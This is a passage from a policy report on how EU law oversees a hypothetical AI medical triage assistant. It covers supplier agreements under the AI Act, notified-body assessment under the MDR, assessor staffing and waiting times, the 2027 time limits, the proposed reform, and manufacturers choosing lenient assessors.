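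The agreement could also promise the customer little. The supplier would decide what the customer "needs", and the Act's only standard for this is the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A dissatisfied customer can complain to an authority, but may be reluctant to because it depends on the supplier. Both sides are required to have an agreement, so an authority could also fine the triage company for lacking one, by up to €30,000 on a turnover of €1 million.

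A supplier that dislikes these duties can refuse to sell its model for high-risk use, since Article 25 does not require it to. If its terms of service ban such use, the triage company must find another model or break its contract. It is hard to tell whether many suppliers will do this. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, credit and employment without human review. That permits high-risk use on a condition, so it is probably not the clear ban that the opt-out in paragraph 2 requires, though OpenAI could easily reword it into one.

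Remote access is enough for a lot of testing. Anyone can send a model hundreds of cases and score the answers, and the ChatGPT Health team found the asthma failures without seeing inside the tool. But a remote customer can't look for the cause of a failure in the model's training or internal workings, and can't keep an old version running after the maker retires it. "Targeted technical access" sounds like more than remote access, but the Act doesn't define it, so a supplier could argue that an ordinary account with a higher usage limit is enough.

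The company could instead download a model and run it on its own machines. It would then control the version and, if it had the engineers, could fine-tune the model as it liked. It would usually lose the documentation, because of the open-source exemption in Article 53. Article 25(4) excuses suppliers of free open-source tools from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, this provision would require the triage company to sign an agreement with a developer that gave its model away and may never have heard of the company, and it's hard to see how that will work.

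Even a supplier willing to share everything could not give a small firm all the information it needs, because some of it doesn't exist until somebody tests the finished product. A model maker that accurately reported the 94.9% score on the scenarios in Bean and colleagues' trial would not have warned its customer that people using the model would score below 34.5%. The maker can tell the triage company where the model is weak, but not how the company's own database, instructions and patients will affect the answers.

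### Where capacity is scarcest

The table applies the five parts of safety capacity to three kinds of small firm. It is a judgement based on the evidence above, because nobody has surveyed firms on these five parts.

| | Uses a finished product | Builds on a model it reaches remotely | Runs a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the risks | Scarcest | Depends on having experts in the field | Depends on having experts in the field |
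| Testing | Scarce, but the vendor should have done most of it | Scarcest | Scarcest |
| Information from the maker | Only the vendor's instructions | Scarce, and should improve from December 2027 | Often only what the developer has published |
| Power to change the system | Little beyond switching it off | Instructions, data and tools, but not the model or its retirement date | High, with the right engineers |
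| Monitoring in use | Scarce | Scarce, especially for what happens to users afterwards | Scarce, especially for what happens to users afterwards |

A firm that only uses a product mainly needs someone who knows how it could go wrong and has time to notice when it does. Few of the firms that DSIT interviewed had given anyone that job. The vendor can't fill this gap completely, because it doesn't see how the clinic or the employer works.

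A company that builds on a model is shortest on testing capacity, mostly because it lacks people. It needs doctors, as well as members of the public to try the assistant, and it would have to repeat some of this work whenever the model changes. A loan, a grant or a shared testing service could help with the cost, but the model's maker would still decide when the company has to repeat the testing.

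## What do medical device assessors check, and are they competent to check it?

Testing is the safety capacity that companies building on someone else's model lack most. For medical devices, a notified body is the only outsider required to examine the product before patients use it. The procedure runs for about five years, from application to renewal. The assessor does some of the work on the company's premises but spends most of the time reading the company's documents.

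The triage assistant's risk class depends on Rule 11 of the EU's MDR, which puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed stroke can kill, so a strict reader might put the assistant in class III. Official guidance is less strict about tools that direct patients to care without diagnosing them, so class IIb is a reasonable guess. The company proposes the class and the notified body checks it. If they disagree, an authority in the company's home country decides.

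### From application to certificate

The company applies to one notified body at a time. It submits a description of the device, the documents of its quality management system, and its plans for clinical evaluation and for monitoring after sale. The notified body, which has seen only documents at this stage, checks that the application is complete, that the product is a medical device, and that its own designation and staff allow it to assess the device. The two then sign a contract that requires the company to pass on reports of serious incidents and allows the notified body to suspend or withdraw the certificate.

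To audit the quality management system, assessors visit the company's premises and compare its procedures with what its people do when they design software, choose suppliers, handle complaints and correct faults. At least one member of the audit team must have assessed the technology before, or the notified body must record why the team can manage without such a person. At a ten-person software company, the auditors mostly interview staff and read records on a screen. They could find that nobody had followed the test plan, or that the developer had approved their own work.

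The auditors must also check suppliers on site when those suppliers significantly affect whether the device conforms, particularly if the manufacturer cannot show that it controls them. Lawmakers presumably had component factories in mind, but the literal wording also covers the firm that made the triage company's language model.

A reviewer checks the technical documentation, which contains the device's design, risk analysis, test results and instructions for use. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body reviews only a sample of a manufacturer's files. Before issuing a certificate, it must review one representative file for each "generic device group" in class IIb and one for each broader category of device in class IIa.

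The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG)'s *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019) tells notified bodies to review at least one further file each year, and 15% of the devices in each group or category while the certificate is valid. A manufacturer with 40 devices in one class IIb group would have one file reviewed before certification and about six in the next five years. Assessors might never review the other 33. A footnote in the 2019 text allowed as little as 5% in the first certification cycle. MDCG revised the footnote in December 2024, according to the consultancy QbD Group's *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released*.

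Even 15% is less than the regulation appears to require. Annex VII calls for a sampling plan under which "all devices covered by the certificate are sampled" while the certificate is valid. MDCG takes this to mean that the sample must cover every group or category, which requires far less sampling. Its guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle which reading is correct.

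The triage company has only one product, so the sample covers its whole range. The reviewer must examine that product's file as deeply as a class III file, against all the safety and performance requirements. A tiny manufacturer therefore gets more scrutiny per product than a large one.

If the reviewer finds the tests inadequate, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself or ask the manufacturer to do so. For a language-model product, asking the manufacturer is much easier, but the triage company would then face the same shortage of doctors and test cases again. From February 2027, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) limits the review of a file to 90 days and the audit to 120, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. These limits may make assessors even less willing to run their own tests.

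Manufacturers of class IIb devices can choose a different route, called type examination. In type examination, the notified body draws up its own test plan and considers the manufacturer's test reports only if a competent, independent body issued them. Manufacturers therefore have some say in how independent their testing will be, and a small firm seems to have little reason to choose the stricter route.

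The clinical evaluation is the company's case, drawn from published literature and its own studies, that the device works as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The notified body examines the literature search, any clinical study, any claim that the device is equivalent to another one, and the plan for collecting clinical data after the device goes on sale. It needs reviewers with clinical expertise and, if necessary, outside experts with current experience of the device or the condition. The reviewers write their own report on the company's evidence, but they don't repeat the studies.

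This can still be very useful. An emergency physician who read the triage company's test cases might well notice that severe asthma was missing. But they would learn little from those cases about how worried people at home describe their symptoms, which is where much of the trouble arose in the trial by Bean and colleagues. The physician could ask for a study with ordinary users, which the company would have to organise and pay for.

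An EU expert panel may comment on the notified body's clinical assessment for certain implants and for devices that deliver medicines, but triage software gets no such outside opinion. Staff at the notified body who took no part in the assessment must review it before the body decides. The body can attach conditions, such as limiting the device to certain patients or requiring a follow-up study.

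The certificate lasts for up to five years. For most class IIb devices, including the triage assistant, it covers the quality management system, and the notified body issues no separate certificate for the product, even if it has read the product's whole file. A clinic that hears that a tool "is certified" may well think the product itself was certified.

### After the certificate

Auditors return at least once a year. As a rule, the same lead auditor may not attend a manufacturer's audits for more than three consecutive years. MDCG expects the auditors to concentrate on the triage company's documents about monitoring after sale, such as complaints, incidents and the company's responses, because its only file has already had its full review.

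These visits show the auditors how the company handles the problems it knows about. They learn about problems in the field largely from the company and the authorities. When the notified body hears of a serious incident, it must decide whether to watch the company's investigation, audit at short notice or have the product tested. Team-NB (2026), the European association of notified bodies, describes access to Eudamed, the EU's database on medical devices, as an "enabler of patient safety". According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, assessors want that access so they can carry out the risk-based oversight proposed in the pending MDR reform. Even with access, they would not see unreported incidents.

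Auditors from the notified body must visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. They test a sample of devices, taken from production or from the market, against the technical documentation. If the devices don't match it, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. This check is suited to catching a manufacturer that secretly changes its materials, as a French company did when it filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

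What would count as a sample of the triage assistant is less obvious. If it runs on a server, all customers use the same copy, and an auditor could see which version is running within minutes. But to check whether the assistant still performs as the file claims, the auditor would have to rerun a large set of cases and have someone score the answers, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The MDR lets the notified body choose the testing procedure, so it could do this, but it would again need clinicians' time.

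The company must also submit planned changes to the design or intended use to the notified body for approval before making them. From 2027, the notified body will have up to 30 days to look at a planned change, 90 days for any further assessment and 20 days to amend the certificate, a total of 140 days if there are no pauses. If the model's maker retires a version with three months' notice, the triage company could be left without an approved replacement.

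The European Commission found that some notified bodies renewed certificates after looking at a few documents, while others did nearly as much as in the first assessment. It has now settled on something close to the lighter approach. For quality management certificates that expire on or after 25 November 2027, the assessor will mainly check the results of earlier audits and file reviews, and whether the company has dealt with any faults found. The assessor may ask for more only if it needs specific information to finish. This saves work but makes renewal unlikely to reveal an omission that the first reviewer missed.

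The Commission's proposed reform of the MDR would further reduce checks after certification. The notified body would still review a representative file before certifying class IIa and IIb devices, but afterwards it would review files only if it had grounds for concern. The TÜV Association's *Sampling* argues that this would make systematic assessment impossible. It proposes instead to use larger device groups, which would cut the number of device codes used for sampling from 2,027 to 930, and to keep the 15% rule for the first three years. It concedes that the present rules disproportionately burden companies with few products.

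The same association, under its German name TÜV-Verband, also warns that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. Its members may benefit from such checks, but its description of the proposed sampling rules is accurate. The change in sampling would matter little to the triage company, because its one file would get a full review before certification anyway. Losing unannounced audits would matter more, because they are the only visits the company cannot prepare for.

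### How assessors qualify

A notified body's designation consists of codes for kinds of device and for particular technologies or characteristics. The MDR's list has a code for software but none for AI, which has a separate system under the AI Act. MDCG's explanatory note, quoted by RAPS, acknowledges that the codes "may be very broad" and that matching staff to them is not always straightforward. The note leaves it to the notified body to make sure that each team knows enough. Holding the software code is therefore weak evidence that anyone at a notified body has tested a language model.

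The main check on the assessors is the joint assessment. Before a country designates a notified body, its authority examines the candidate together with a team that normally consists of one expert from the Commission and two from other member states. They visit the candidate and review its procedures, staff records and safeguards for independence, and the candidate has to correct the failings they find. The outside experts matter because a country may be reluctant to fail one of its own organisations.

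Joint assessments of notified bodies began as a voluntary programme in January 2013, according to Maxwell's *Much ground already covered by joint assessments of EU notified bodies*. Imprecise rules on designating and monitoring notified bodies were then contributing to "an uneven level of protection" for patients, according to an earlier impact assessment quoted in the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). In September 2013, the Commission made joint assessments compulsory under the old device laws. The MDR kept them and also requires complete re-assessments. MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022) set the first re-assessment three years after notification and later ones every fourth year, but the Commission has since lengthened the intervals.

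Between re-assessments, national authorities monitor the notified bodies, and the Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence. If a member state fails to act against a body that no longer meets the requirements, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the body's designation. National authorities must also undergo peer review every three years.

Joint assessments are a decent test of whether an organisation has qualified people and sensible procedures. They are a weaker test of its judgement, since the first one takes place before the body has certified anything under the MDR. They also have not made assessors consistent. By 2026, each of the 53 notified bodies for medical devices and diagnostics had passed one, yet the Commission still found "inconsistent and divergent interpretations" of the rules on price quotations, timelines and renewals. Bodies that differ on these administrative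 matters may still judge clinical studies alike, though clinical studies are much harder to judge consistently.

The rules on staff are more concrete. A product reviewer needs a relevant degree and four years' experience with healthcare products or in related work, including two years with the device or technology under assessment or the scientific questions it raises. A quality management system auditor also needs four years' experience, including two in quality management. The notified body must set specific criteria for people who assess software, as it must for those who assess sterilisation or clinical evaluation.

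How well this works for the triage assistant depends on what counts as "the technology". If it means language models, qualified reviewers will be scarce, because few people had worked on them in medicine for two years when manufacturers first submitted such products. If it means medical software, someone who spent two years testing infusion pump controllers would qualify. In exceptional cases, a notified body may authorise a person who cannot fully demonstrate the qualifications, if it justifies the decision to its authority.

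Notified bodies can use outside experts for parts of an audit or product review but not the whole of either, and their own employees must take the final decision. Notified bodies must also have enough in-house expertise to judge the outside experts' work, including people who can "scientifically challenge the clinical data". These people need not be specialists in the condition concerned, but they must recognise when they need one.

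### How many assessors there are

All 53 notified bodies reported their staffing as of 31 December 2025 in a survey commissioned by the European Commission. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives the results in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time employees as one.

| Staff at the end of December 2025 | Full-time equivalents |
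|---|---|
| All staff in conformity assessment | 4,897 |
| Of these, employed by the notified bodies | 3,765 |
| Of these, external contractors | 1,132 |
| Staff with relevant clinical expertise | 854 |

The total had barely changed in six months, but the number of employees had risen 4% and the number of contractors had fallen 11%. The notified bodies reported about 15,000 clients, counting a company twice if it makes both medical devices and diagnostics or uses two notified bodies. That is roughly one assessor for every three clients, and one person with clinical expertise for every 18.

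Whether notified bodies have enough staff depends on how many files are waiting, and the figures give almost no information about the separate question of competence. The survey counts both a cardiologist and a dentist as clinical expertise, and it has no category for software expertise, let alone AI expertise. An average of 16 clinical staff per notified body could include one body with a hundred and another with three. A headcount also doesn't show how many hours an assessor spends on each file, or how often a reviewer's objections lead the company to change its product.

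Regulators could get more useful figures by sending the same file, with a few deliberate flaws, to several notified bodies and counting how many flaws each one found. For an AI product, a flaw might be a test set that overlaps with the training data, or a group of patients missing from the study. Hospital laboratories take a similar test when they analyse samples whose true values the organiser already knows. The MDR's rules on staff and procedures do not require notified bodies to take such a test.

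### What assessors ask about AI

Notified bodies were dealing with AI long before language models, mainly in software that analyses medical images. The German notified bodies' group, IG-NB, wrote a questionnaire, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, and Team-NB adopted a version of it for Europe in 2024. It asks who in the company is competent in machine learning, what the device is for and on whom it will be used. It also asks where the data came from, who labelled them and how the company kept training and test data separate. Other questions cover the choice of model, its performance in different groups of patients, and how the company will notice if performance declines.

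The questionnaire also covers devices that keep learning from patients after sale. The notified bodies do not consider these certifiable unless the manufacturer ensures that they operate safely within the limits it has validated. In practice, this pushes manufacturers to freeze their models before release.

These are sensible questions, and a company that can answer them has probably done the work, but they suit a company that trained its own model. The triage company could describe its patients, test cases and monitoring in detail, but it could say little about training data or labelling, and it cannot freeze the model.

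In June 2025, MDCG and the AI Board, a committee of member states set up under the AI Act, published joint guidance on how the Act fits with medical device law. Manufacturers can keep one quality management system and one set of technical documentation for both, so the notified body reviews a single file. The guidance does not set a minimum accuracy for any kind of device, so the reviewer still has to judge whether the manufacturer's own target is good enough, as with any other product.

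### How much evidence has been published

Outsiders cannot read the files, but they can count published studies. Radiology is the best field for this because it has many AI products and a public register of those with a CE marking. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) searched for peer-reviewed papers, published up to March 2023, on all 173 products in the register. They found papers on 66% of the products, so about a third were on sale without one.

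Most of the 639 papers measured accuracy, meaning how often the software agreed with a reference diagnosis. Only 31% of the products had a study that looked at doctors' decisions, patients' outcomes or costs. Of the papers, 45% were independent of the company that sold the product, and 16% reported prospective studies, in which researchers plan the data collection in advance instead of using existing scans.

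An earlier count, led by van Leeuwen with much of the same group and published in 2021, found papers on 36 of 100 products and evidence beyond accuracy for 18. Publication therefore improved quickly, but the independence and design of the studies did not. These counts are not evidence about language-model products, which had hardly reached the market by March 2023.

Such counts of published papers do not show that notified bodies let products through without evidence. Assessors review the technical documentation, which can include unpublished studies, rather than published papers. Under the MDR, they must keep what they read confidential from everyone except the authorities. A manufacturer may have good reasons not to publish, and a paper can describe an older version of the software. Some products in the register also obtained their CE marking in class I under the rules before the MDR, when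 no assessor needed to look at them.

Outsiders have little public information with which to check the assessors' work. Manufacturers must write a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for software in classes IIa and IIb, which include most diagnostic AI. Companies don't volunteer much either. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked radiology products for transparency in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*. The scores ranged from about 6% to 61%, with a median of 29%, and information about the training data was among the main gaps.

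The counts and the assessors' reply fit two explanations. Perhaps the unpublished files contain solid studies that companies don't publish. Or perhaps reviewers accept a retrospective test on a few hundred scans from one hospital, because the law sets no minimum and the file is otherwise in order. National authorities could tell which is closer to the truth, since they must review some of each notified body's assessments of technical and clinical documentation, but the public sees only a summary of their annual reports.

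## Have there been enough medical device assessors?

A notified body can judge the triage company's evidence only if it accepts the company as a client and has people free to read its file. In the first years of the MDR there were too few notified bodies, which is partly why EU lawmakers kept postponing deadlines. The shortage has since eased. Most bodies now take new clients, and some laid off staff in 2025. Getting a new certificate still usually takes more than a year, and hiring more assessors would probably remove only part of that delay.

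### Few bodies and postponed deadlines

The MDR and the IVDR, its counterpart for diagnostic tests, became law in 2017. They required more clinical evidence for both new products and products that had been on sale for years. Assessors also had to requalify through joint assessments. As a result, the work grew while the number of organisations allowed to do it shrank.

When the MDR took effect on 26 May 2021, the number of designated bodies was "very low", according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the text of the pending reform. By that month, the bodies had received 2,721 applications under the new rules and issued 340 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, which has surveyed them for the Commission since 2023. The Commission partly blames the designation process, which it calls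 fragmented and lengthy.

Lawmakers responded by giving everyone more time:

- In April 2020 they moved the start of the MDR from May 2020 to May 2021. The official reason was the pandemic.
- In January 2022, four months before the IVDR took effect, they lengthened its transition period.
- In March 2023 they moved the end of the MDR's transition from 26 May 2024 to 31 December 2027 for higher-risk devices and 31 December 2028 for the others.
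- In June 2024 they extended the diagnostics transition again, to the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 depending on the risk class.

The 2023 extension also revived some old certificates that had already expired, according to a summary from the European Parliament. To benefit from the extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024, among other conditions. Between February and June of that year, the number of applications rose by more than 5,500, the steepest rise in the series.

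| | Notified bodies, devices and diagnostics | MDR applications so far | MDR certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 12,125 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,704 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,594 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 31,902 | 18,010 |

The number of certificates grew sixfold in three years, while the number of bodies grew by about a third. Bodies that had just qualified in 2023 were presumably gaining experience, and the early applications were reaching the end of the process.

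In an October resolution, the European Parliament (2024) described the extensions as a way to help industry adapt and to keep products on the market. They probably did both. The Commission now calls them "only a short-term solution", which is fair. The extensions also gave manufacturers whose old certificates now last until 2028 much less reason to finish their files this year.

### How long is the queue?

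By 28 February 2026, notified bodies had received 31,902 applications under the MDR and issued 18,010 certificates. The difference, 13,892, is not the number of manufacturers waiting.

The biggest problem is that some 9,724 of the applications came from manufacturers that wanted to alter something their existing certificate covered. A notified body can approve a change without issuing a new certificate, so a change it approved two years ago may still be in the total with no matching certificate. The total also includes the 989 applications that notified bodies refused and those that manufacturers withdrew. A manufacturer that moves from one body to another may be counted twice.

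Other quirks have the opposite effect. One application can lead to several certificates, and many certificates replace earlier ones. Only 9,664 were first-time certificates, according to a separate count in the survey.

The subtraction leaves the number of open applications very uncertain, as two rough calculations show. If notified bodies had finished every change and none had led to a certificate, about 3,200 applications would still be open after removing the refusals too. If we leave out changes and refusals and count only first-time certificates, about 11,500 would still be open. The real figure could lie outside this range because the survey gives no number for withdrawals.

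The counting has also changed. Running totals should never go down, but between October and December 2025 applications fell from 31,864 to 31,101, and first-time certificates for quality management systems fell from 7,069 to 6,060. The institute attributes this to a few bodies changing how they count. In the February 2026 survey, bodies sorted 24,058 files by how long it took to sign a contract, yet reported only 20,698 signed contracts. The growth over three years is far too large to be explained by these inconsistencies, but a change of a few hundred between surveys is almost meaningless. The data lack a count of the files open on a given day, with their ages.

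### Why a certificate takes more than a year

The survey's waiting times are more useful. Of the 47 bodies that had issued a new certificate for a quality management system, which is the kind the triage company needs, 62% typically took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract and 30% took 6 to 12 months. Where the device also needs its own certificate, 31% of bodies took 19 to 24 months and 10% took longer. These percentages count each body equally, however many clients it has.

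Reaching a contract does not usually add much time. It took less than two months for 65% of files and more than six months for about 6%.

How much of this is a shortage of assessors? When a notified body refuses an application, the survey asks why. Bodies had recorded 524 reasons by February 2026:

| Reason for refusal | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Product outside the body's designation | 156 |
| Incomplete application | 131 |
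| Other | 109 |
| Wrong classification, or not a medical device as claimed | 85 |
| Too few resources at the notified body | 30 |
| Wrong assessment procedure | 13 |

Lack of resources accounts for 30 of the recorded reasons for refusal (under 6%), and that count is best read as a minimum. At least 465 of the 989 refusals have no recorded reason. The survey also leaves out everything that happens before an application, when a body with no free staff can discourage a manufacturer by, for example, quoting a start date two years away.

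The 156 refusals for products outside a body's designation are hard to interpret. Some manufacturers may have picked the wrong body and can apply to another. Others may have had trouble finding a body designated for their kind of product, which would be a shortage not visible in total staff numbers.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of December 2025 found that 48 of the 52 bodies for medical devices were taking new clients. Forty-eight bodies said manufacturers were asking to submit their technical documentation later than planned, and 46 of these said the delays affected their schedules. Clients had asked to postpone audits at 31 bodies. Manufacturers would be unlikely to ask for postponements on this scale if places were scarce.

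The files that do arrive are often incomplete. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of submissions had satisfactory documents at the outset. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, reported that 65% of MDR files lacked at least half of the required information (Eglovitch, 2026, *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*).

All of this comes from the notified bodies, which would rather blame manufacturers than themselves. Manufacturers could reasonably reply that notified bodies interpret some of the rules differently from one another, as the Commission has found, so a file that satisfies one body may look incomplete to another. Nobody has published a breakdown of how long each file spent with the assessor and how long with the manufacturer.

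Still, a large share of incomplete files is to be expected when nine out of ten clients are small or medium-sized. If nobody at the triage company has ever written a clinical evaluation, it will probably write a poor one, and the notified body will send it back with questions. The ban on consultancy prevents the notified body from explaining how to write a better one, so the company tries again or pays a consultant. Some of the waiting time therefore comes from small firms' lack of expertise, which assessors are supposed to make up for.

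### Staff per client

At the end of 2025, notified bodies had 13,619 clients for medical devices and 1,380 for diagnostics, and roughly one assessor for every three clients. If each assessor works 220 days a year, that is about 72 days of assessor time per client, about 12 of them from someone with clinical expertise.

Large companies have more products and surely take up more than their share of assessors' time. They are about a tenth of the medical device clients whose size is known. If each took five times as much time as a smaller client, smaller clients would still get about 50 days a year each. That sounds like plenty for a company with one product and one file.

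But assessors also spend those days on annual audits, planned changes, training, travel and re-reading the same file after each round of questions. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the number of MDR certificates rose by about 5,800, little more than one per assessor. The average also doesn't show whether a body has the right specialist free when a file needs one.

More than half the device clients (7,044) come from outside the EU, so comparing the number of European assessors with the number of European companies would overstate their capacity.

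According to Eglovitch, Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, reported that internal assessment staff fell by 8% in 2025 and subcontractors by 21%. Over the second half of the year, the institute recorded a rise in internal staff and a fall in contractors, with almost no change in the total. The two surveys cover different periods and probably different sets of bodies, but both found that bodies had cut back on contractors. Team-NB said that its members had been "forced to lay off staff" because manufacturers were submitting fewer files, and that some bodies might close.

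This could produce another shortage. At the end of 2025, 22 of the 52 bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with certificates under the old rules had moved all the intended devices to the MDR, and none said that all its clients had. The transition ends in December 2027 for higher-risk devices, and Team-NB estimates that training an assessor takes 12 to 18 months. A body that let people go in 2025 and starts hiring again in early 2027 will not have its new staff ready until after that deadline.

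Notified bodies depend on fees, so they can't afford to keep idle assessors for long. Each extension of the transition gave manufacturers more time but took work away from the bodies that had hired for the original deadline. Whether there are enough assessors therefore depends a good deal on the year and on whether manufacturers expect the deadline to hold.

### What it costs a small manufacturer

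About 2,400 of the medical device clients whose size is known, or 19%, have fewer than ten employees. About 5,200 more have between 10 and 50, and the triage company would be in this group.

There is little public information about what manufacturers pay notified bodies. The MDR requires the bodies to publish their standard fees, but an hourly rate doesn't help a company much if it doesn't know how many hours the work will take. The European Commission found that notified bodies' quotation practices varied so much that manufacturers could not get a reliable estimate of the total cost. When it asked for comments on the reform in autumn 2025, many respondents said that the costs of complying were especially disproportionate for small firms. Affected companies have an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, because a large manufacturer can spread the cost of one audited quality management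 system across 40 products, while the triage company has only one product.

Delay may well cost more than the fees. Suppose the triage company pays each of its ten employees €60,000 a year. Over 15 months it would spend €750,000 on staff while it waited for permission to sell its only product. It could give them other work or sell in a country with a quicker procedure, but many start-ups could do neither and would need investors willing to wait.

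A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, cited by Eglovitch, found that more than half of medical device companies in the EU had reduced their range because of the two regulations' complexity. Team-NB also counted 1,090 certificates withdrawn during 2025. The reasons included financial difficulties, discontinued products and poor results from unannounced audits, but the association's count doesn't show how common each was.

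Not every withdrawn product is a loss to patients, and a count of withdrawals doesn't distinguish the useful products from the rest. Lawmakers tightened the rules because they thought some devices had too little evidence behind them, so a manufacturer that drops a product rather than run a study may be doing what they hoped. However, the Commission's evaluation found that some niche and innovative devices had become harder to get, and concluded that this harms patients.

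### Time limits from 2027

The Commission's first remedy is Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977, which sets maximum times for each stage of an assessment. It covers contracts signed from 25 February 2027. Notified bodies may pause these time limits while they wait for the manufacturer to answer questions or correct faults, but only a limited number of times.

| Stage | Maximum time | Pauses allowed |
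|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the application and signing the contract | 30 days | 1 |
| Auditing the quality management system | 120 days | 4, plus 2 for each additional site |
| Reviewing a product's file | 90 days | 4 |
| Deciding and issuing the certificate | 20 days | 1 |
| Assessing a planned change | 30 days, then 90 if it needs more work | 5 in total |
| Amending the certificate after a change | 20 days | 1 |
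| Reviewing a certificate for renewal | 90 days | 3 |
| Deciding on the renewal | 20 days | 1 |

For a device like the triage assistant, the audit and the file review must run in parallel, so the longest path takes 170 days (30 + 120 + 20). The part after the contract takes 140 days, or less than five months, compared with the 13 to 18 months that most bodies report now.

Much of the difference could remain because reviews can be paused. The regulation limits the number of pauses but not their length, which the body and the manufacturer agree between them. If the triage company needed six weeks to answer each of four sets of questions about its file, the 90-day review would last about 260 days. Time spent waiting for an opinion from an outside authority, such as the European Medicines Agency or an expert panel, doesn't count towards the 90 days or the limit on pauses. The body and the manufacturer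 can also agree on extra pauses if the manufacturer submits its file in instalments.

The limits therefore mainly restrict the delay that assessors cause. If the assessors are right that incomplete files cause most of the delay, a company like the triage firm will gain little. The regulation would help more if files now sit unread for months, but nobody outside the notified bodies knows how often that happens.

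The first 30 days start only when the body has received a complete application. The body itself decides whether the application is complete, so an overloaded body could delay the start. A body that misses a deadline can't refuse the certificate for that reason and must continue until it reaches a decision. The company doesn't get a certificate automatically, so it would have to complain to the authority that supervises the body.

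The price rules may be just as useful to small firms. A quotation must give the estimated cost of the audit and of the file review, along with typical costs for later surveillance and unannounced audits. The body must warn the manufacturer before the bill rises more than 10% above the estimate. By 30 April each year, starting in 2028, each body must publish how long its assessments took and their median total cost.

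Hogan Lovells' *EU moves to align Notified Bodies’ practices under the MDR and IVDR*, a law firm's summary, expects these reports to let manufacturers compare notified bodies and to increase competition. The reports will show the triage company which assessors are quick and which are cheap, but not how many problems each one found.

### The reform of the MDR

The second remedy is to give assessors less to do. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would abolish the five-year limit on certificates, in addition to the lighter sampling and lower risk classes for software. Instead of renewing certificates, notified bodies would periodically review devices in proportion to their risk. The Commission estimates that the measures it could quantify would together save more than €3 billion a year.

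The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment, saying that there was no time and that the simplifications had no viable alternatives. It published a separate paper on the savings instead. That is a weak basis for judging how the cuts would affect safety, although the Commission also had its evaluation of the existing rules, which found a lot of duplicated work.

The proposal would also add some capacity. It would widen the range of expertise in the EU's expert panels and expand their advisory role, after the evaluation found too little technical and regulatory advice at EU level. The Commission could charge for this advice, with lower fees for small firms. Experts from the Commission and other member states would join the regular monitoring of notified bodies, which national authorities now mostly carry out.

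Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) reports that EU health ministers adopted the member states' common position on 8 December 2026, five days after the vote in Parliament's health committee. Member states and Parliament must still agree on one text. TÜV-Verband, whose members include notified bodies, welcomed parts of the ministers' position but objected to a general reduction in checks. It would rather reduce checks and costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. That would save assessors' time where it is least needed, but a first-time applicant like the triage company has no such record.

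A manufacturer whose old certificate is still valid has good reason to wait, since the new rules may require less of it. Team-NB expects submissions to keep falling until lawmakers vote.

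## Do manufacturers choose lenient assessors?

When an assessor sends back a file with questions, the manufacturer can do the missing work or look for an assessor that seems more lenient, which is called forum shopping. In 2012, undercover reporters found lenient assessors in Europe without much trouble. It is much less clear how many manufacturers went looking for them. The best measurements of the temptation to forum shop come from car emissions tests in New York.

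### Why a manufacturer can shop around

A certificate from any notified body is valid throughout the EU, so a product certified by a Slovak body can be sold in Germany without another assessment. The manufacturer chooses the body and usually pays it for years, so a body with a reputation for being difficult could lose a lot of income.

A manufacturer needs only one lenient body to get a device approved. Suppose each of 14 bodies would reject a dangerous device nine times out of ten, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. The figure would be lower if the bodies tended to make the same mistakes, and higher if they differed in strictness but had the same average rejection rate. No manufacturer would pay for 14 full assessments, but it can learn a lot by questioning the bodies before it chooses one.

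Most reasons for preferring one assessor over another are innocent, such as language, expertise, waiting time or price. A quick, cheap assessment may be efficient or shallow, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

In 2011, Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the medical devices centre at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told Congress that European manufacturers could pick the assessor, or notified body, they expected to be least stringent. Cohen and Billingsley, in *Europeans are left to their own devices*, quote him and cite a meeting at the British regulator where it was noted that some notified bodies had only two or three staff. Shuren was defending his own agency's system, and he was describing what the European rules allowed, so his testimony is not evidence of how often manufacturers chose lenient bodies.

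The same article reports that when the journalists asked notified bodies why they had approved devices that manufacturers later recalled, the bodies treated the reasons as confidential because the manufacturers were their clients. Hospitals therefore had no good way to avoid products that had passed a weak assessment, and weak bodies had little to fear from hospitals.

### The invented hip implant

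In October 2012, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* published an undercover investigation in which reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer with a new artificial hip, the Changi TMH. The hip was fictitious and modelled on a metal-on-metal hip recalled in 2010 on safety grounds. The reporters' dossier included test results showing potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, so an attentive assessor had a reason to refuse the hip.

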